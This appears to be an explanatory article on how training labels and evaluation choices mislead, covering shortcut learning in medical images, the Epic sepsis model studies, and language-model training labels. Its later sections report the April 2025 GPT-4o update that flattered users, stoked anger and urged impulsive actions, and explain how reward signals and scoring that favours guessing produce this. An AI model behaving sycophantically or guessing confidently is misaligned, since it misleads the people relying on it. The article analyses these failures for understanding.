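Performance dropped for simpler models as well as complex ones. Another possible explanation was that "positive" meant different things in the two datasets, since images in scientific papers probably show clearer signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but performance still dropped.

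Even the outside scores of 0.70 to 0.76 may be too high. Networks can also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so if either is related to the diagnosis in both datasets, it could account for part of those scores. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. That share is hard to measure exactly, and they audited their own reconstructions, not the published models. But the swapped markers leave little doubt that the networks used irrelevant details.

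### What newer studies report

Researchers have since documented shortcuts in several kinds of medical image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the scanner's manufacturer in MRI, surgical markings on skin, and chest drains in X-rays. It also cites work showing that networks can pick up cues that people can't see, including signs of a patient's age, sex or race, so inspecting images by eye isn't enough to rule out shortcuts. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) adds hospital workflows to the sources of shortcuts.

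Changing the type of network is unlikely to stop a model from learning shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a study of COVID-19 X-rays, found that five types of network detected artificial differences in image contrast and sharpness about equally well, and interprets this as a sign that such shortcuts are properties of the dataset and the task.

*RoentMod* (2025) proposes a less obvious source of shortcuts. Many current models learn to recognise many findings at once from the text of radiologists' reports. If two findings often occur together, a model may use one as a stand-in for the other, so it might report an enlarged heart because it has detected fluid around the lungs. The researchers built a system that makes synthetic changes to X-rays, and their tests suggest that state-of-the-art models may rely on shortcuts. A shortcut of this kind could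 go undetected in a test at another hospital, because the same diseases tend to occur together there too.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the scanner example, the mark predicted the diagnosis better than appearance did, so every well-trained model would follow it. But suppose the two clues had been right in the same 85 of every 100 training cases and wrong in the same 15. A model that followed either clue would then fit the training data equally well, and would be 85 per cent accurate at the first hospital. At the second, a model that followed appearance would still be 85 per cent accurate, while one that followed the mark would be 50 per cent accurate.

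D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Breiman had already shown with 100 small networks that equally accurate models can differ internally. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether such models also behave differently in new conditions.

Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details of training such as the starting weights. Their accuracy on the ordinary test images was almost identical, with a mean of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated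 ones.

A second experiment used ten networks, again identical except for the seed, that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their AUROCs varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. There were fewer photographs from the new camera type, but this did not easily explain the difference. Two of the networks had almost the same calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

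Larger models did not remove the problem. A bigger network, first trained on 300 million images, averaged 55.5 per cent accuracy on the pixelated test, a large improvement. But its copies still differed on images with reduced contrast, where the standard deviation of their accuracy was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. If a shortcut is the best predictor in the training data, avoiding it lowers the score on the ordinary test. In the skin example, accuracy would fall from 95 to 85 per cent. But when the process is underspecified, a model that avoids the shortcut may do just as well on that test, so developers can look for such a model without accepting a lower score.

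### What can change between development and use

Distribution shift is any difference between the data behind a model and the cases it meets in use. Write P(X, Y) for how often each combination of inputs and label occurs. It can be split in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y).

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. For example, a clinic might start to see older patients while the risk at each age stays the same. A model that learned the risk at every age remains correct, but one trained on few older patients may do badly because its estimates for them were always poor.

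In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. A disease might become rarer while still looking the same on an X-ray. The AUROC stays the same, but the probabilities become wrong. Suppose a model calibrated for a population in which 10 per cent of patients are ill gives one patient a 30 per cent risk. At a screening centre where only 1 per cent are ill, the same image implies a risk of about 4 per cent. If developers know the new rate, they can correct the predictions without retraining the model.

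In concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes. For example, the marked but harmless-looking lesion's chance of being cancerous fell from 77 to 15 per cent. Whether P(Y | X) changes can depend on which inputs the model receives. The biology of the lesion was the same at both hospitals, so P(Y | X) would have stayed the same if X had contained only the lesion's appearance. A change in recording can also cause concept shift, as when the hospital in the fever example begins to test all its feverish patients. DeGrave and colleagues used the term in a narrower sense when they checked whether "positive" meant the same thing in both datasets.

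Real shifts often combine several changes. The Mount Sinai and NIH data differed in the patients' ages, the rate of pneumonia, the look of the images and the rules for labelling.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

A model's score can change considerably on new test data, even when the data are carefully collected to match the original set. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, using the same website as the original, a similar period and the same instructions to paid workers. Every model they tested did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 83 to 72 per cent.

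Overfitting to the old test images over years of competition is an unlikely explanation for the loss of accuracy. The newest models should then have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. Overfitting could still account for a similar loss in all the models.

Recht and colleagues then varied how they chose images from the same pool. For each candidate image, they knew what share of the workers had said it showed the named object. They compared three versions of the test set, each checked by hand for wrong labels.

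| How the images were chosen | Average agreement among workers | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement matched to the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Agreement of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three test sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same source, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between them. That is about as large as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding the earliest kind. A score of 72 per cent on ImageNet therefore depends on how the pictures were chosen as well as on the model.

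The table does not fully explain the original drop. Models did 12 points worse on the first version than on the old test set, even though its level of agreement closely matched the old set's (0.73 against 0.71). The match may be less close than it looks, because the agreement figure for a new image could come from as few as ten workers. Recht and colleagues suspect small differences in how the workers judged the images, but they could not identify what made the new ones harder. Although the old test set was much less reliable for predicting accuracy on new photographs, it was still useful for comparing models, because a model that did better on it nearly always did better on the new one.

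### Do the remedies work?

The most obvious remedy is more varied data. If the skin model's developers pooled equal numbers of images from both hospitals, the mark would agree with the diagnosis in 72.5 per cent of cases and appearance in 85 per cent. A model that couldn't tell the hospitals apart would follow appearance whenever the two clues disagreed, and would be 85 per cent accurate at both hospitals. But a model that could tell them apart, as Zech and colleagues' networks could, would keep using the mark at the first hospital, and the data would not determine what it should do at a third hospital.

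Pooling data from both hospitals had mixed effects in the pneumonia study. The network trained on the pooled data scored 0.931 on images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana, the widest gap of the three networks. It also had the highest Indiana score, although the confidence intervals overlapped and it had more training images. A developer who chose the network with the smallest gap would have picked the one with the lowest Indiana score. Pooling is safer if the developer also balances the sources so that each has the same share of positive cases. Identifying the hospital then no longer helps the model predict the diagnosis, but the model can still use shortcuts that work within each hospital.

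Other methods use data from several sources and favour relationships that hold in all of them. In the skin example, appearance agrees with the diagnosis in 85 per cent of cases at both hospitals, whereas the mark agrees in 95 per cent at one and 50 per cent at the other, so these methods should keep appearance and drop the mark. This requires at least one source in which the shortcut fails. If both training hospitals used their scanners in the same way, the mark would look as stable as the lesion's appearance. A related approach trains a model to ignore anything that reveals an image's source. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this can't work for the early COVID-19 datasets, because the source and the diagnosis coincided, and a model that ignored one would have to ignore the other.

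In a 2020 comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training, when carefully tuned, did about as well on several image benchmarks as methods designed to handle data from new sources. Recht and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, where a model trained to resist deliberately altered images lost about as much accuracy on their new test set as expected from its original score.

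Some newer results are more encouraging. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained networks to imitate the internal layers of specialist "teacher" networks. They tested them on images in which artificial shortcuts were equally common in every class and so no longer predicted the class. The method had the best overall AUROC for every type of shortcut, and at least matched a network trained on clean images. The network trained on clean images did much worse when the artificial features appeared, so features it had never learned to use could still disrupt its predictions.

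The researchers planted the shortcuts in these tests, and a known shortcut is easier to deal with than an unknown one. The results therefore don't overturn the 2020 finding, which covers only the methods and benchmarks of its time. For now, a claim that a special method makes a model robust is convincing only if the developers compare it with well-tuned plain training, using test data from a source that neither model was trained or tuned on.

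### Is a shortcut harmless where it continues to hold?

A shortcut may do no harm if it also holds where people use the model. If a hospital uses the skin model only on its own patients, with the same scanners and habits, the model will be 95 per cent accurate if it relies on the mark and only 85 per cent accurate if it doesn't. People accept weather forecasts that work for reasons they don't understand.

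But the shortcut has to hold for the decision that people are making. The pneumonia network's 0.931 would be accurate for a pooled queue of patients from Mount Sinai and NIH. A doctor at Mount Sinai compares Mount Sinai patients with each other, and the figure for those patients is 0.805. The skin model's use of marks raises a similar doubt. Staff marked the lesions that already worried them, so much of the model's accuracy may come from reproducing their suspicions.

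Zech and colleagues discuss how a model meant to detect collapsed lungs could instead learn to detect the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat them. X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung often show a tube as well, so the model might do well on test sets from many hospitals. In an emergency department, it could miss patients who have just arrived with a collapsed lung, because they don't have a tube yet.

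## Why did studies of one hospital sepsis model reach such different verdicts?

A treatment in hospital records can reveal a diagnosis, just as a chest tube can in an X-ray. This is one reason researchers disagree about the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and it contributes to about one in three US hospital deaths. Epic Systems built the model to run inside the electronic records it supplies to these hospitals. The model's published AUROCs range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.94.

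Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a form of logistic regression that turns a patient's record, including antibiotics, into a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes (every 20 in one account). In Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Karandeep Singh, who helped lead an early outside evaluation, said that Epic's label counted cases hospitals had billed as sepsis and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The label therefore recorded the sepsis that clinicians noticed, at the time they noticed it, while the target is sepsis itself, including cases nobody has noticed yet.

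### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic told customers that the model's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 18 per cent of all hospitalisations but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Only 12 per cent of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. Doctors gave 60 per cent of the missed patients timely antibiotics anyway. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could help most.

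*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital to see whether the model's warnings came before doctors had acted. Doctors who suspect sepsis don't wait for a patient to meet the formal criteria. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, they had already ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria) or a measurement of lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen.

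These orders reflect the doctor's suspicion, and the model uses them as inputs. Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics at 2.00 and the patient meets the criteria at 2.55, a gap of 55 minutes, which is the median in the Michigan data. If the score jumps at 2.15 because antibiotics now appear in the record, an ordinary evaluation counts this form of leakage as a correct warning 40 minutes before onset, even though the doctor has learned nothing new.

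Kamran and colleagues took the highest score from each hospitalisation and repeated the test with earlier and earlier cut-off times. The AUROC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge, 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and 0.53 with only those from before a blood culture order. In the paper's main result, which used only scores from before the earliest of the four kinds of order, the AUROC was 0.47 and the model flagged only one in five sepsis cases. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) summarised this result as "no better than a coin toss".

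Losing the doctors' suspicions accounts for only part of this fall, because an earlier prediction also has less information to work with. The median record contained 22 clinical orders when the first sign of treatment appeared, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the same two cut-offs, while the AUROC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. This comparison suggests that more than half of the fall would have happened even if Epic's model had not relied on orders.

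Warnings also came late in two county emergency departments. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits there in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* and found a median lead time of zero minutes.

### Version 2 and the studies of 2026

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many decision trees and uses a research definition of sepsis, called Sepsis-3, as its label. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Its inputs still include the medicines a patient has received, along with age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments and procedures. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

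Three studies published in 2026 tested version 2:

- Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits) at four health systems. Each had tuned the model to its own patients and was using its alerts.
- Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham health system, without showing the scores to staff.
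- Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, tested the standard copy, without local training, on 31,951 encounters at three hospitals around Boston. Staff didn't see these scores either.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled earlier results for version 1 and obtained an AUROC of 0.65. In the table, "encounter" means that each stay or visit counts once, and "score" means that every prediction counts separately.

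| Study | Version | Definition of sepsis | Time window | Unit | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | 1 | Surveillance criteria, or billing codes with clinical signs | Before onset | Encounter | 0.63 |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | Surveillance or Medicare criteria | Whole stay | Encounter | 0.87 |
| | 1 | Same | Before criteria met | Encounter | 0.62 |
| | 1 | Same | Before blood culture order | Encounter | 0.53 |
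| | 1 | Same | Before any of four orders | Encounter | 0.47 |
| Patel and colleagues | 1 | Varied | Varied | Encounter | 0.65 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | Sepsis-3 | Before criteria met | Encounter | 0.65–0.84 |
| | 2 | Sepsis-3 | Before criteria met | Encounter | 0.82–0.92 |
| | 2 | Sepsis-3 | Next 4 hours | Score | 0.75–0.86 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | Sepsis-3 | Before onset | Encounter | 0.89 |
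| | 2 | Medicare (SEP-1) | Before onset | Encounter | 0.94 |
| | 2 | Surveillance (ASE) | Before onset | Encounter | 0.85 |
| | 2 | Sepsis-3 | Next 8 hours | Score | 0.84 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | Sepsis-3 | 8 hours before onset, or whole stay if no sepsis | Encounter | 0.86 |
| | 2 | Sepsis-3 | Next 8 hours | Score | 0.62 |
| | 2 | Sepsis-3 | Next 8 hours, repeat alerts muted | Score | 0.53 |

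### What counts as sepsis

No single laboratory test can show whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying a rule to patients' records. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection, which usually means that a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an organ failure score that has worsened by at least two points. SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge hospitals' care, requires at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body together with organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance, requires a culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction.

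Dutta and colleagues tested the same model's scores, for the same patients at the same hospitals, against all three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 gave 5,832 cases, ASE 3,881 and SEP-1 2,366. The AUROC ranged from 0.85 for ASE to 0.94 for SEP-1.

Which sepsis definition the model predicts best also depends on the performance measure. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model did best on Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained on, because the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.24 for Sepsis-3 and 0.16 for SEP-1. This area summarises positive predictive value across thresholds, so it tends to be larger when cases are more common. A random score would get about 0.029 for Sepsis-3 and 0.012 for SEP-1. The model's area was therefore about 8 times that of a random score for Sepsis-3 and 13 times for SEP-1.

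Sepsis-3 avoids the inconsistencies of billing, but it still depends on what clinicians do. A patient with sepsis who never receives a culture and antibiotics doesn't count as a case, so a model's correct alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2026 study. Researchers also apply the definition differently. Tuttle and colleagues used a shorter organ-failure scale than Wong and colleagues, and Dutta and colleagues dated the onset of sepsis to the earliest culture or antibiotics.

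Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran and colleagues' test and found that, for Sepsis-3, removing scores from after a culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC. This offers little reassurance, because that choice of onset had already excluded nearly all of those scores. A lactate order can come earlier, and excluding scores from after that order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The area under the precision-recall curve rose, which suggests that sepsis was more common in the remaining sample, so some of the drop in AUROC may reflect a change in patients.

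The formal onset may also be too late a deadline for a warning. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. In the four-system study, version 2's median warning came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before that point, depending on the health system. Some warnings that count as early might therefore come after a doctor would want to begin treatment, although eight cases are too few to say how often.

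### One result per patient, or one per prediction

Because the model updates its score throughout a stay, evaluators have to decide what counts as one prediction. Suppose a patient develops sepsis 24 hours after arrival, and the model's hourly scores are above the alert threshold at hours 2, 14 and 20. A patient-level evaluation takes the highest score before onset and records one success.

A prediction-level evaluation checks whether each score was right about a set period, such as the next eight hours. The eight scores from hour 16 to hour 23 should all be high, but only one is, so the model gets one hit and seven misses. The alerts at hours 2 and 14 are false alarms. If staff mute alerts for eight hours after each one, they miss the alert at hour 20 because of the one at hour 14, leaving two false alarms and no correct warning. With a 12-hour window, the alert at hour 14 would have been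 correct.

Tuttle and colleagues made this comparison on real patients. The AUROC was 0.86 at the patient level and 0.62 at the prediction level, and muting reduced it to 0.53. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommended for an initial evaluation, there were about 6 false alerts for every true one at the patient level and 24 at the prediction level. A nurse who receives every alert would see something closer to the second ratio.

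They argue that patient-level scoring tends to make a model look better than it is, partly because patients without sepsis often leave quickly and so have few chances to trigger a false alarm. In their data, half of the encounters without sepsis lasted less than five hours. But the bias can also make a model look worse. In Kamran and colleagues' study of inpatients, those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while the others stayed for a median of 86. A useless model that produced a high score at random once in every 1,000 readings, with three readings an hour, would flag 23 per cent of patients over 86 hours but only 1.5 per cent over 5 hours, so it would seem to rank patients in the wrong order. Real scores change more slowly, which makes the effect smaller, but it could have lowered the 0.62 and may help to explain how an AUROC fell below 0.5.

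Scoring individual predictions doesn't fully explain Tuttle and colleagues' low AUROC, because the other two studies also did this and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86. Both of those studies used locally trained copies of the model. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission, starting at hour two, and averaged the results. Each hourly AUROC compares patients who have been in hospital for the same time, so the model can't raise its result by giving higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common. The studies don't show how much each difference contributed.

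### Which patients are in the test

The studies of version 2 included people who visited an emergency department and went home. These visits made up 68 per cent of the encounters in Dutta and colleagues' study, and only 0.3 per cent of them involved Sepsis-3, compared with 10 per cent for patients admitted from the emergency department. The AUROC was 0.75 among the admitted patients and 0.89 overall. A score that only separated people who went home from everyone else would have an AUROC of 0.82 on these data. The pneumonia networks gained in the same way from recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. Recognising who is well enough to go home doesn't help a doctor decide which inpatient is developing sepsis.

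The model's performance also varied between hospitals. Lyons and colleagues tested version 1 at nine networked hospitals in 2023, and its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish in patients who are already very ill. In the four-system study, version 2's AUROC was likewise lowest (0.82) at Michigan's specialist hospital and highest (0.92) at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that serves many poorer patients.

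The pooled figure of 0.65 averages over this variation. Nine of its 11 sites come from Lyons and colleagues' study. The other two are the Michigan studies, whose periods overlap, so the pooled figure probably counts many hospitalisations twice. Patel and colleagues used 0.62 from Kamran and colleagues' results, although a different time window would have given 0.87 or 0.47. They estimate that 99.7 per cent of the variation between sites reflects real differences rather than chance. A hospital could therefore learn little from the average about how the model would perform on its own patients.

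### How much better is version 2?

The fairest comparison comes from the four-system study, which tested both versions on the same patients. Version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and version 2 had 0.82 to 0.92, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. Comparing the 2021 figure of 0.63 with the new 0.92 would exaggerate the improvement, since version 1 reached 0.84 at one of these health systems, slightly above the range Epic had originally claimed.

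Version 2 also had advantages in this test. It had been trained on labels based on Sepsis-3, the definition used to score it, and each health system had tuned it locally. The comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from the new label, the tuning or the new algorithm. Still, Epic's own tests of version 2 gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the company's figures broadly agree with the outside results.

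The comparison with clinicians is more encouraging than it was for version 1. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, version 2 still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. However, staff could see its alerts, and an alert that prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics can help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition, which makes the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after version 2 was introduced, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1. The two studies that hid the scores from staff can't have this problem, and their encounter-level AUROCs were in the same range.

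A high AUROC did not prevent false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 74 to 87 per cent of flagged encounters did not involve sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but 20 per cent of its flagged encounters involved sepsis, compared with 26 per cent at Oregon Health & Science University. The AUROC at Oregon was 0.85, but sepsis was more than three times as common there. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting.

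The 60 per cent figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model could not have warned about any of them in time, it caught about 42 per cent of all cases there.

### Epic's replies and the effect on patients

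Epic disputed the 2021 findings, saying that Michigan's low alert threshold would naturally produce more false positives. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic considers a higher threshold suitable for attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it could not reduce the 67 per cent of cases missed, and the AUROC of 0.63 doesn't depend on a threshold. Michigan's setting of 6 was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic had suggested.

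The disagreement over definitions is harder to settle. Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. He considered billing codes alone too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The researchers also criticised the secrecy around commercial models. Epic replied that its customers' administrators can see the formula and inputs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. That access lets a hospital check the model, but it doesn't extend to outside researchers.

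Epic also said that the system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina. According to Healthcare Innovation, the study associated the system with a 4 per cent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients, but other changes in care could have contributed. An study by Burgin and colleagues, cited by Kamran and colleagues, found that patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics sooner when a hospital used the model. The later studies of version 2, from 2026, can't establish whether using the model reduces deaths either. In two of them, staff could not see the scores, and Wong and colleagues did not design theirs to measure the effect on deaths.

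## What serves as ground truth for a language model?

The sepsis studies reached different conclusions partly because they used different labels for the same condition. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from a different kind of label at each stage of training. In pretraining, the label is the next piece of an existing text. Later stages use people's ratings of the model's replies and the results of automatic tests. None of these labels directly records whether a reply is true and useful, which is what users want.

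### The next token

Pretraining splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The input is the text so far, the label is the next token, and the loss is log loss. Suppose 100 passages in the collection begin "The capital of Australia is", and 80 continue with Canberra and 20 with Sydney. The prediction that minimizes this loss gives Sydney a probability of 20 per cent, so a model that writes by sampling from its predictions will name the wrong city one time in five. The labels correctly record what people wrote, including the 20 passages that are false.

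*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining leads to false statements even when every training text is true. Its main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the best a model can do under log loss is to give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That prediction is perfectly calibrated, but if the model writes out one of the dates, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. A forerunner of the paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), made the same distinction between predicting text and generating it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

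Their general result compares writing with a true-or-false quiz. Half of the quiz consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half of random false ones. Let |V| be the number of possible valid statements and |E| the number of possible false ones. The model "accepts" a statement if its probability of writing it is above 1/|E|. Then

err ≥ 2 × err(quiz) − |V|/|E| − δ,

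where err is the probability that the model writes something false, and err(quiz) is the share of quiz statements it gets wrong. δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the probability that the training text gives them.

The inequality follows from the two ways a model can fail the quiz. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write the statement. If it rejects valid statements that are common in the text, a calibrated model must still give the rejected statements as much total probability as the text does. The valid statements among them can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to false ones. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ should also be small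 after pretraining, since otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would reduce the log loss.

Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how many facts a model will get wrong. The method uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong. The exact theorem subtracts corrections, which lower the bound to 18 per cent for a calibrated model with 100 million training examples. The labels are right in this example, so m equals m*, and the errors come from the gap between f and m. More text closes that gap only if it contains the missing birthdays.

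A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues stress that the errors are inevitable only for models that closely imitate the training text. Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but they argue that the usual scoring discourages it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0.

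"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions, then awarding 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p exceeds t. With a target of 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, so an answer that is 80 per cent likely to be right has an expected score of −1. Ordinary scoring rewards guessing because it deducts nothing for mistakes, so any answer that might be right has a positive expected score. This argument doesn't establish how much of current models' false output results from that reward. Measuring that would require training similar models under different scoring rules.

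### Ratings and the reward model

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on ratings. In a common arrangement, people see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score, r. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

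P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the reward model gives two replies equal scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a reply that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

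A rater's choice stands in for the quality of the reply. Suppose raters can't check the facts, and 60 per cent of them prefer an agreeable but wrong reply to a correct but unwelcome one. A reward model that accurately predicts their choices will score the wrong reply 0.4 higher. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards higher scores. Unless something else in the training counteracts this, the model can end up giving the agreeable reply nearly always, even though only 60 per cent of raters preferred it.

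OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

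A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 20 per cent, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because its measures, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, favoured flattering replies. Like the new training signal, they recorded whether a user liked a reply at the time.

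OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). That is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so its account can't establish how much those ratings contributed. Feedback over a longer period might be a better label, though it would still have to combine the preferences of very different users. In its original announcement, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all.

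### Passed tests

For programming and mathematics, developers can replace the rater with an automatic check. For example, the label for code the model writes can be whether it passes a set of tests. Flattery doesn't affect the results, but the tests cover only what their author thought to check.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of this kind, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each one began as a bug report or feature request that the project's developers later resolved. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it isn't shown. Some of these tests check that the problem is fixed, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

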